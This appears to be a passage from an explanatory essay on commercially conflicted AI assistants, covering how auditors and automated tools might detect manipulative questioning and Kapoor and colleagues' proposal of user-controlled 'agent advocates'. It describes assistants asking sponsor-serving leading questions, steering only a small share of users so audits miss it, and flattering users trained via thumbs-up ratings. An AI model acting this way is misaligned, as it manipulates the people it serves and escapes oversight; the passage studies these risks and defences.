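Labelling adverts would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a sponsor sells heavily cushioned running shoes, and the assistant asks, "Would you like extra cushioning to protect your knees?" Many people will say yes. The assistant then recommends the sponsor's shoes, clearly labelled as an advert, and can truthfully say they match what the shopper asked for. The shopper can see from the label that the sponsor paid for the recommendation, but not that the payment also influenced the question. The shopper may also read the recommendation less carefully after answering, as people do even when an assistant has no hidden motive.

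### Checking the questions for bias

People can read an assistant's questions, which is a good reply to some of these worries. A feed may learn from millions of clicks without producing a single sentence that a user could dispute. If an assistant records "wants extra cushioning", the shopper can look at the question behind that record, object to it and delete the record. The written profiles that Radlinski and colleagues proposed would make such corrections easier. But this safeguard depends on people noticing the error, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that they often won't.

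An outside auditor could compare wordings more systematically by randomly assigning people either the company's question or a neutral one. With the rates in the news-summary example, about 40 people per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference is much harder to detect if the assistant leads only a few users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If it used the leading question with 2% of people, the overall share of yeses would rise by only about half a percentage point, and the auditor would need more than 120,000 people per wording unless they could work out which users to look at.

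Using software to analyze the conversations is cheaper but so far unreliable. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to their 1,035 conversations. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was clearly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). The methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what most of them are for, but the presence or absence of such language doesn't reliably show how much a conversation changed someone's mind.

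The researchers also asked four language models to predict each participant's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions were partly informative. But the best model's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, only slightly better than the 15.7 points from predicting no change for anybody.

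### An assistant that answers to its user

Kapoor and colleagues would rather remove the conflict of interest than try to detect its effects. They propose agent advocates, assistants that users control and that act only in their users' interests. These could run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see what the assistant did and decide what data it kept. Two people doing business online could each have their own agent instead of relying on one platform that profits from both.

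They recognise that this won't happen by itself, because the large platforms already have the users, the data and the money. They call for capable AI models that the platforms don't own, and for public access to the computing power to run them. They also want common technical standards and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out other people's agents. An agent could carry a credential certifying that it has a duty to its user, and independent clearing-houses could watch for fraud and for agents that manipulate each other.

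One objection is that people may prefer platform agents, which will probably be more convenient. Kapoor and colleagues answer that agents can fall anywhere between platform agents and agent advocates, and that society should move as far towards advocates as it safely can. Another objection is that a company selling agent advocates would face the same temptations as everyone else and might later stop serving its users' interests. They accept this, and it is one reason they want openly available models, which a company can't quietly turn against the people who run them. They also concede that nobody has fully solved the technical problem of making an agent loyal, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Their paper argues for a policy and doesn't test whether agent advocates would ask fairer questions.

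In the flight example, an agent advocate should have no commission to earn, so it would gain nothing by getting more travellers to say "direct". That is a substantial advantage over a platform agent. But it could still flatter its user, especially if it ran on a model that another company had trained on thumbs-up ratings. Users who trained their own agents by rewarding replies they liked could also teach them to flatter.
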